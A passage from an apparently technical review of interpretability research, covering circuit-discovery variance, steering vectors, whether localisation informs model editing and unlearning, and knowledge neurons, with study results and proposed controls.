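Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary sentences. Fewer than half produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and the mean was 14%, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of typical size. Most components were in early layers in 48% of the circuits and in late layers in 44%.

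Much of that conflict came from comparing small circuits with large ones. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% of pairs of random circuits. The searches therefore gave some information about location, but a single search would not justify a confident claim that the behaviour is in the early layers.

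### A more stable method, and the role of wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to the way EAP-IG computes its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope along the path between two prompts. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the slope on each stretch of the path by the change in the activation over that stretch, then adds the products.

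Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path and from 3 to 4 in the second. The margin rises by 2 for each unit of activation up to 3 and is flat after that, so it rises by 6 in total. EAP-IG gives 4 × (2 + 0)/2 = 4, while CEAP gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6.

In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues compared circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts. The CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, which is good evidence that better scoring removes some of the noise. Wu and colleagues used a single sentence template in each sample, which removes another source of variation, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Méloux and colleagues.

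The circuit found for a task depends heavily on the prompt template. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately and saw that GPT-2 small used two groups of circuits to make verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups hardly overlapped. Franco and colleagues found similar clusters for the John-and-Mary sentences. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word the task in endless ways. Training models with fewer nonzero weights did not solve the problem, because it increased the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

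This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrases. One possible reason is that they averaged scores over many prompts before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates. They also did not paraphrase the subject–verb sentences, which are Wu and colleagues' main example.

### Different connections, same computation

Low overlap does not prove that the model computes its answers differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed models a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and the models had to copy the next word. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

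The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with words from the other ranges. In the four larger models, the connections that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading difference "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The tests detected the two mechanisms, but they could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the copying task.

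Mahale tested this explanation by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so the circuits did not seem interchangeable. But this is weak evidence that *accurate* circuits do different things, because many of the smaller circuits were right only about half the time. Pairs of the largest circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, and their kappa stayed low because their few errors fell on different prompts.

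A study should test the repeatability of the result it plans to use. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two samples of examples gave circuits whose connections overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from those circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Such a result would support using the vector, but not naming individual connections as the ones that drive the behaviour.

### Do different abilities use different parts?

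Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, such as verb agreement and plurals, and five were functional, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If models had a distinct region for grammar and word forms, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and little with the functional ones.

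The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. These figures are well above chance, since random circuits containing 2% of a model's connections would overlap by about 0.01. But the difference between 0.15 and 0.11 is too small to suggest a separate region. Even the circuits for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country for a capital, overlapped by only 0.43.

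Circuit size affected these figures too. The verb-agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the connections on average, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%, so their overlap could be at most about 0.24. Every circuit also included all the MLP blocks. Removing the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

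Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. Formal tasks also clustered together, more clearly when the circuits consisted of whole components or neurons instead of connections. The two abilities therefore seem to use somewhat different mechanisms, but not two separate sets of parts. Measuring overlap alone would not have revealed this difference.

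### Finding the letter instead of the content

A search can be repeatable and still find the wrong behaviour. When a test compares the probabilities of "A" and "B", any component that helps to print the right letter affects the difference between them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one first-layer head from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the level of guessing. The model's score rose by 0.4 points on science questions in another format and fell by 1.3 points on school mathematics. The head seems to serve the multiple-choice format, though someone who had tested only MMLU might have called it a knowledge head.

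*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the roles of attention heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model when it answers multiple-choice questions. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching label and raise its logit. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the behaviour of the correct-letter heads does not fully carry over to labels other than A, B, C and D.

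Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering vectors follow an answer's letter or its meaning. Four models judged whether an action was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers built each vector from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. Once A stands for "expected", a vector towards "expected" should favour A if it carries the meaning, but still favour C if it carries the letter.

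With the original letters, the vectors raised the target answer's margin by 4.63 on average. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the margin between the original letters still rose by 3.00, while the margin between the intended meanings fell by 0.33. In all five reassignments, the effect on the original letters was larger than the effect on the intended meanings. A weaker effect remained with the labels X/Y/Z and 1/2/3, so the vectors' effect depended partly on a label's place in its series.

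The letters' logits were especially sensitive to a few directions, which made up 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but accounted for 96.3% of this effect. Gao and colleagues also built a vector purely from gradients of the differences between letter logits, and it had almost twice the effect. Sensitivity analysis of an A-or-B margin starts from the same kind of gradient, so its results could also reflect the letter rather than the answer's meaning. However, a Qwen model followed the meaning more than the letter on average, and on a second dataset of moral judgements the meaning had the larger effect in all five reassignments.

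Swapping the answer labels on half the prompts cancels simple letter biases, provided the scores keep their signs when averaged. It can't cancel the effect of the correct-letter heads, because they identify the right letter whichever way the labels are assigned. To separate these heads from heads that help choose the content of the answer, a researcher also has to score the answers written out in full and check whether the same heads still matter.

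### Controls for a localisation study

Researchers should choose components on one set of wordings and measure their effect on another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studied heads that copy names, measured their effect on new names and sentence templates. Repeating the whole search on the new wordings is a separate check, because the original components may still have an effect there even if a new search would rank others higher.

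The selected components also need to be compared with random sets of the same size and type from the same layers. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing five selected heads from a small OLMo model lowered accuracy on one task by 80.5 points. Removing matched random sets of five heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average, because removing almost any five heads from the first layer was destructive. The selected heads had only 1.4 times the effect of the random ones, although a comparison with a single random set had suggested twice the effect.

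One random set is never enough for comparison, because results can vary widely between sets. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), steering accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650 across five matched sets of 29 heads in an audio model. The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. If the selected components beat all R random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.005 for 200.

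The comparison is harder to pass when the control sets match the selected heads on more than layer and size. *Copying Before Suppression* compared the selected heads with 200 sets matched on six measured features. The selected heads improved one measure by 0.319, just ahead of the best matched set at 0.316, but at least one matched set did better on another measure. The result was much clearer in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), where removing the identified heads reduced the measured effect by 12% to 24% in four models. Removing random sets changed it by almost nothing on average, and none of the 400 random sets had as large an effect as the identified heads.

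To test specificity, the researcher runs the same search on an unrelated behaviour, such as verb agreement, and checks how much that behaviour suffers when the components found for the target behaviour are removed. If two searches for the target behaviour overlap by 0.6 and each overlaps by 0.5 with the search for verb agreement, most of the repeatability comes from parts that matter for both behaviours. The unrelated task should use the same answer format, so that shared components for outputting answer letters don't look like part of the target behaviour.

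Finally, the researcher should run the search on a copy of the model with randomised weights. Méloux and colleagues warn of "dead salmon" results, named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. A randomised model has learned nothing, but gradient norms can still be larger in some layers because of their size or position. If the same layers score highly in both the randomised and trained models, the pattern probably comes from the architecture or the scoring method. The comparison should use raw effects, because dividing by a randomised model's tiny preference margin could make noise look like a large contribution.

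## Control: whether a located part is the best place to change the behaviour

Researchers often check a localisation by editing the part that the search ranked highest. The reasoning runs:

1. A search locates a behaviour in component C.
2. If the behaviour is in C, changing C should be the best way to change the behaviour.
3. Changing C does change the behaviour.
4. So the search was right.

A successful edit to a component is evidence that the behaviour is located there only if a comparable edit elsewhere would probably have failed. Suppose component A adds 3 to the preference margin and component B adds nothing. Removing A reduces the margin to 0 and removing B leaves it at 3, so a search correctly places the behaviour in A. But retraining B to add −6 gives a margin of −3, the same result as retraining A to add −3.

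The assumption that a behaviour's location is the best place to change it can also be false. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, started the dispute over this assumption. They point out that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the chosen place is necessary, or whether it is the best option. It helps to separate three claims:

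| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Editing works here | An edit to C changes the behaviour |
| Editing works only here | Equally well-chosen edits to other parts of the same size fail |
| Editing works best here | The best edit to C beats the best edits elsewhere, at the same cost to other abilities |

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing, a localisation method, with ROME, an editing method. Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed both and used tracing results averaged over many facts to decide which layers to edit.

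Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", the word "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks at one token and measures how much of the probability returns:

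tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised)

If the restored outputs bring the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5.

ROME adds uvᵀ to W, the matrix that writes an MLP block's result to the residual stream. For an input k, this changes the block's output by (v·k)·u. ROME sets v so that v·k is large for the subject of the fact and small for most other inputs, and sets u so that the new answer becomes likely.

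Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and measured the rise in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If knowing where a fact is stored helped with editing, edits should have worked better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

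These percentages slightly overstate the case against tracing. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably lies between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and making a correct answer more probable. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

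Fact forcing, the kind of edit most closely related to tracing, copies the tracing experiment by adding noise to the subject, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. When Hase and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The noisy input seems to be the reason, because changing the target answer or lowering its probability instead of raising it made little difference. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

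Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, and editing shows where changing the weights alters the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others have added. A successful edit therefore does not confirm the tracing results, though they may still be correct. Tracing has been of some use in choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found large effects, than at other tokens.

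### Optimised edits at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where the evidence from editing looked much stronger. Earlier work had reported that steering 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B made its answers more truthful. The earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a vector to the output of each of those heads while the model wrote. The vector was the average difference between the head's outputs for true and false answers, scaled by how much the outputs vary in that direction.

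Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness times informativeness, so that evasive answers would not score well. Steering the selected heads produced far better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the standards of most localisation studies, this would be good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

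The comparison is flawed, however, because the steering vectors come from the same activations that the researchers used to select the heads, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector. Suppose answers become more truthful whenever a head's output moves in the direction (0, 1). At head A, true and false answers differ by (0, 1), and at head B they differ by (1, 0). Adding the average difference works at A and does nothing at B, but adding (0, 1) would work at both. The simple intervention therefore tests only whether one recipe finds a good edit at each head, and a different edit may work at a head where that recipe fails.

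Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at any chosen set of heads by training the vectors on pairs of true and false answers, using a form of preference fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained the output matrices of all the attention layers. The optimised edit at the 16 selected heads was about as good as this unrestricted edit. But optimised edits at the random heads, which had looked useless under the simple intervention, were often just as good. The success at the selected heads was therefore no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

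Editing 16 heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. Five matched full tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would match full tuning. However, the strength of each edit could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so the edits were less local than "a single head" suggests. For truthfulness, the experiment refutes the claim that an edit works only at the located part, but the choice of head still matters, since the other 19 heads did not match full tuning.

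The one exception was multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. On these scores, the selected heads remained slightly better than random heads even with optimised edits. A preference margin is a score of this kind, so a search based on it could find heads that matter somewhat more for the margin, even though other heads control the written answers equally well. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this.

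### A direction that controls choices but is not needed

An intervention can be very effective even when it acts on something the model does not need. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose which one to do. They used the choices to score how much the model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the residual stream. They then steered the model by adding the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other.

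Steering with the direction at layer 23 moved the probability of choosing the steered task to about 0.01 or about 0.99, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. But removing the direction from the residual stream at every token did not change the model's choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering was strongest.

Steering along the direction controlled the model's choices almost completely, but removing it hardly changed them, so either test alone would have been misleading about how much the direction matters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the choice over many other directions. They also consider that removing any one of 5,376 dimensions might be too small a change to matter, but this does not fit well with their control, in which removing random directions changed more choices than removing this one (agreement fell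 to between 75% and 96%). They claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one. Likewise, the steering of Qwen3-4B towards long-term options, described earlier, shows by itself only that steering works where the researchers applied it.

The best layer also depended on the method. The probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering worked in layers 17 to 26. In a further experiment, activations at the token that ends the user's message were replaced with those from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. This changed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and almost none at layer 24 or earlier or from layer 35 on. Steering probably works in earlier layers because it acts on the tokens of the tasks, before the model has gathered the choice at the end of the message. Each layer range is therefore right only for one intervention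 at one set of tokens, and none is the single location of the preference.

Even when a probe predicts a behaviour well, steering may not work anywhere in the model. The probe predicted preferences better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma (a correlation of 0.946, against 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer), but Qwen's largest steering effect was about one fifteenth of Gemma's. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so steering might have worked at another layer or with another method.

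### Searching for the best layer directly

A researcher can find where steering works best by trying every layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and short-sighted choices between rewards. For each behaviour and layer, the steering vector was the average difference in activations between examples that show the behaviour and matched examples that show its opposite.

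The best layers formed a narrow band in each model, but the band's position differed between models. It was layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, it was layers 17 to 19. A researcher who used Llama's best relative depth in Qwen would therefore have steered at too early a layer.

After Raj fixed the layer and strength, the effects held up well on new examples. The target answer's share of the probability rose by 0.124 on average, but barely rose with random vectors or vectors built from shuffled labels. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but as Raj notes, it does not show that the model uses the direction for the behaviour. The controls also do not compare layers with each other.

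Steering also damaged other abilities. Raj looked for the strongest steering that would lower scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three general tests, then checked both the steering effect and the drop in scores on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, the search returned no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the check. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Even these settings lowered scores on school mathematics, which was not among the three tests, by an average of 10 points.

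Raj chose the layer only for its effect on the behaviour and considered side effects afterwards. The sweep therefore shows where steering is strongest, but another layer might give the same change in behaviour with less damage. The results also come from choices between two options, and only some of them carried over to free writing. Steering could raise or lower flattery as intended, but steering in either direction slightly increased made-up content.

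### Cases where localisation helped

Some experiments do find that localisation improves editing. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs from the training data of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Given the first 50 tokens of any of these paragraphs, the model reproduces the next 50 exactly. They computed gradients for an objective that makes a memorised paragraph less likely while keeping predictions on other paragraphs the same, then fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps.

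Training only the selected weights removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights did, and changed other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not achieve the goal at all. When the aim was to replace the memorised paragraphs with alternative versions, training the selected weights worked about as well as training all of them.

The result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because here the localisation and the edit both use the gradient of the same objective. Fine-tuning the random weights may have failed only because ten steps were too few for weights with small gradients. The experiment is good evidence that sensitivity shows where a brief fine-tuning run will be efficient, but weaker evidence that the paragraphs are stored in those weights, especially since Stoehr and colleagues found that patching methods identified other components.

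Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether the kind of localisation matters. They fine-tuned only selected components of three models to change which sport the models associate with chosen athletes. They compared two ways of selecting components, using the same number of weights for each. The first was causal tracing, which measures effects on the final answer. The second targeted the middle stage where a model looks up the fact. To find this stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and selected the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

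The edits to the lookup layers were more thorough. When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format not used in training, models with these edits gave the new answer more than 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the old answers after edits to the lookup layers, but as much as 63% after edits to the components from causal tracing. Selecting components by their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worse.

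Guo and colleagues attribute this to the components each method finds. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to find components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those components leaves the fact available in earlier layers, so another prompt or a little retraining can bring it back. In support of this explanation, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with nearly 100% accuracy in models edited at the components from causal tracing. However, the advantage was small when the task was to change the sport of every athlete in a category. On a more varied set of facts, relearning was so hard after every kind of edit that the test could not reveal a difference between them.

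### Removing knowledge from a known location

When a localised edit does no better than a random one, the localisation may have been wrong. Researchers can rule this out by deciding in advance where training will write new information.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used facts about invented authors. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it should later forget, changing only a random 10% of its "value vectors", the vectors that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

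Lee and colleagues found no detectable difference between changing the true location and changing the other location. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. With one removal method in Llama-3.1-8B, the true location scored 0.619 and the other location 0.625. Across four removal methods and two models, no difference was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the tests could have missed a small benefit, but the average gap between the two locations was never more than 0.018. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, changing the other location again worked about as well as changing the true one.

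These experiments contradict the claims that an edit works only at the located part and that it works best there, even when the localisation is perfect. But the scores measure what a model outputs immediately after the edit, and the facts could still be easier to recover after one edit than after the other.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into groups and wrote each group's details into its own random 5% of the weights in all but the last two layers. They then applied three existing removal methods and a simple method for which they specified the weights to change.

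Precision here is the probability that a method's changes favour a random weight from the right set over one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 and the method that was given the location scored 0.915. Both methods made the model forget the addresses almost equally well, although the existing method targeted the right weights barely better than chance. This is more evidence that successfully changing a behaviour is weak evidence of where that behaviour is located.

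Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on details of other people and counted how many of the removed addresses reappeared. The fewest reappeared with the method that used the known location. This supports the view that precise removal lasts longer, but there were exceptions. For numbers, such as phone numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant, and with one of the less precise methods the larger model leaked no phone numbers. The methods also differed in their training objectives, and the main comparison did not include the same objective applied to a random set of weights of the same size. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the objective, or from changing fewer weights, rather than from using the known location.

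Lee and colleagues used the right control but did not test relearning, which Boglioni and colleagues tested without that control. An experiment with both the control and a relearning test would show whether removal lasts longer when the location is known.

Developers can also choose where a model will store certain knowledge during its original training, so that they can remove it later without a search. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained this way took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn the removed material, the same as a model never trained on it. A model that had the material removed after ordinary training relearned it within 50 steps. This strongly supports controlling location in advance, but it does not show that a search could find an equally good location in an ordinary model.

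### Locations that move during fine-tuning

A localisation describes the model before the edit, but fine-tuning can change which parts matter. Suppose a task depends on components B1 and B2, and unrestricted fine-tuning would make it depend on A1 and A2 instead. Training only B1 and B2 prevents that shift and may give a worse result.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeated a circuit search throughout fine-tuning in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The circuits changed substantially, even on a task where the model was already more than 85% accurate. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues argue that localised fine-tuning has looked successful partly because researchers mostly test it on factual knowledge, which relies more on the stable MLP blocks.

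Some of this movement may be sampling noise, which affects all circuit searches. Chen and colleagues found that the attention parts of their circuits also varied more between samples of prompts, which would make those parts appear to move more. Comparing the change during training with the change between repeated searches on the unchanged model would separate the two effects.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes repeated searches for influential modules, as part of a method that removes abilities from a model. When only the random seed changed, the rankings agreed well (rank correlations were close to 0.7 or higher), but neighbouring modules with similar influence sometimes replaced one another in the list. Such a result can support editing somewhere in that part of the model, but it gives little reason to prefer one module over its neighbour.

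## Storage: whether a sensitive part holds the concept

A component can control an answer without holding any of the information in it. To show that a component stores a fact or concept, a researcher needs evidence of three things:

1. The component's weights carry content specific to the concept, so a different fact would require different weights there.
2. Other parts of the model read this content when they produce an answer.
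3. Changing only this content alters related uses consistently and leaves unrelated ones alone.

For example, if an edit makes Toronto the capital of Canada, the model should also name Toronto when someone asks where Canada's parliament sits. It should still name Paris as the capital of France.

A parameter that scales signals like a volume knob fails the first condition. Suppose the margin for "Ottawa" over "Toronto" is m = k·s, where s = 3 is the signal for this fact and k = 1 is the scaling parameter. The slope with respect to k is 3, and setting k to zero removes the whole margin, so k scores high on both sensitivity and contribution. But k also scales the signal for every other fact, and its value doesn't indicate which city is the capital.

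A relay, which carries content during a run without storing it, is harder to tell apart from a store. Its output differs between prompts about Canada and France, so a probe could detect the capital there. On a prompt about Canada, replacing the relay's output with the one from a prompt about France would change the answer to "Paris". But the relay would have the same weights if Canada's capital were Toronto.

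A lookup table with an entry for each country meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what we claim it stores. If the model uses a second table to complete "Ottawa is the capital of", changing the first table doesn't change that answer. The first table then stores the association from Canada to Ottawa, but not the whole fact.

A store can also have no measurable influence, if another component holds a copy of the fact.

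### Damaged brains, radios and microprocessors

Neurologists faced this problem in the 1870s. They knew by then that damage to one region in the left half of the brain usually made a patient speechless. In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), Hughlings Jackson named the spot he believed was most often damaged in such patients, but he declined to place speech there, arguing that locating the damage that destroys speech is different from locating speech.

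Hughlings Jackson's patients also showed why related uses matter. One man could neither say nor write "Gold is yellow" but readily understood the sentence when someone else said it. Hughlings Jackson inferred that the man's brain still had processes for words and placed them in the undamaged right half. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' experiments, some edited models no longer gave an athlete's original sport, though probes could still detect it.

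In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, because of how the remaining parts interact. That doesn't make the removed part a howl suppressor. Similarly, removing a component from a language model shows how the rest of the model behaves without it, which may reveal little about what the component itself does.

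Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed single transistors from a simulated microprocessor running video games, and found that some removals stopped one game but not the others. The game itself is in the program, and such a transistor only helps carry out operations that the game needs. The usual test of specificity, with the other games as controls, would still make the transistor look like a store for that game. Altering the transistor could only break the game or leave it running, so moving a platform or changing a score would require editing the program.

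### Reading storage from gradients

Some researchers infer storage directly from gradients. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, ask where a transformer stores each of several behaviours. They let the model respond to a prompt, then ask it a question about the response, such as whether it was happy. The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" is a preference margin. They compute the gradient of a score based on this margin with respect to the keys and values that each attention layer derived from the prompt, and repeatedly shift those keys and values to raise the score. Finally, they compare the size of each layer's keys and values before and after:

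layer score = log ‖H\*‖ − log ‖H‖

where H is the original set and H\* the final one. The final layers scored highest for avoiding fear, avoiding disgust and protecting private information. Early layers scored highest for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The score measures how much an intervention enlarged certain activations. It doesn't compare weights, so it can't show what any layer stores. It can also miss effects of the intervention. If a layer's activations change from (3, 4) to (5, 0), their length is still 5 and the layer scores zero. Cai and colleagues set negative scores to zero, so a layer whose activations shrank also scores zero.

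In another of their experiments, they replaced the gradient with random vectors but still searched for the step size that most improved the model's rating of its own output. In Llama 2, this reduced the toxicity of the text from 0.440 to 0.264, compared with 0.285 using the gradient. In Mistral, the gradient did slightly better (0.282 against 0.296). If random changes to the activations can produce the desired behaviour, the layers that the gradient changes most need not be where the model stores it.

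### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the more specific claim that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They started from the idea that an MLP block works like a memory. Its first matrix detects patterns in the input, each neuron's activation measures how well the input matches one pattern, and the second matrix writes a vector for each neuron in proportion to its activation.

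They studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, and searched for neurons as follows:

1. Write several prompts for one fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
2. Score each neuron by integrated gradients of the correct answer's probability, on a path from zero to the neuron's normal activation.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
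4. Keep only neurons that pass this test on more than 70% of the prompts, then adjust that percentage until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

The fourth step removes neurons that respond to only one wording. It also largely determines how many neurons the search returns, so the reported average of 4.13 per fact is not evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons.

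The other results are more informative. Among 27,738 facts, two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2%.

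The neurons also responded to the content of ordinary web text. For the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, their average activation was 5.77 on a sentence stating the fact and 1.27 on a sentence recommending Dublin as a place to visit in Ireland.

This is fair evidence that the neurons respond to particular relations, and often to particular facts, but weaker evidence that they store those facts. A 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.43, so most of the support for the answer remains in other parts of the model. Dai and colleagues also examined neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, and most of those they identified were in the top layers. A neuron there could amplify a city name that earlier layers had already retrieved. Zeroing or doubling its activation would then have the same effects as if it stored the fact.

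### Grammar neurons and edits that do not spread

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every tested combination of a plural word and a noun. By the measures used for facts, grammatical number was about as localised as a fact.

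Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which the search hadn't used. It had the same effect on "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

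The interventions also rarely changed which word the model preferred. Across four sets of sentences, suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the choices between the right and wrong word. A change in probability can therefore be consistent and easy to interpret even though the rest of the model still determines the answer.

They then tested whether ROME edits to an MLP block carried over to related statements. The edits succeeded on at least 96% of the statements they targeted, but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

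The edited model also completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but this test is less convincing because the answer would still be correct if Rome were the capital of both countries. The unchanged answers about Ottawa and tooth pain are better evidence that the edit didn't alter the whole fact.

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP blocks store patterns for producing tokens, which they don't consider knowledge. Part of this dispute is about what the word "knowledge" means. A model with separate entries for "toothache" and "tooth pain" would store real information in both, and editing one would leave the other unchanged. The experiments are evidence against a single store that serves all these uses, but not against a separate store for each association. ROME could also have changed the output for one wording without changing the original store.

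### The same neurons for nearly every fact

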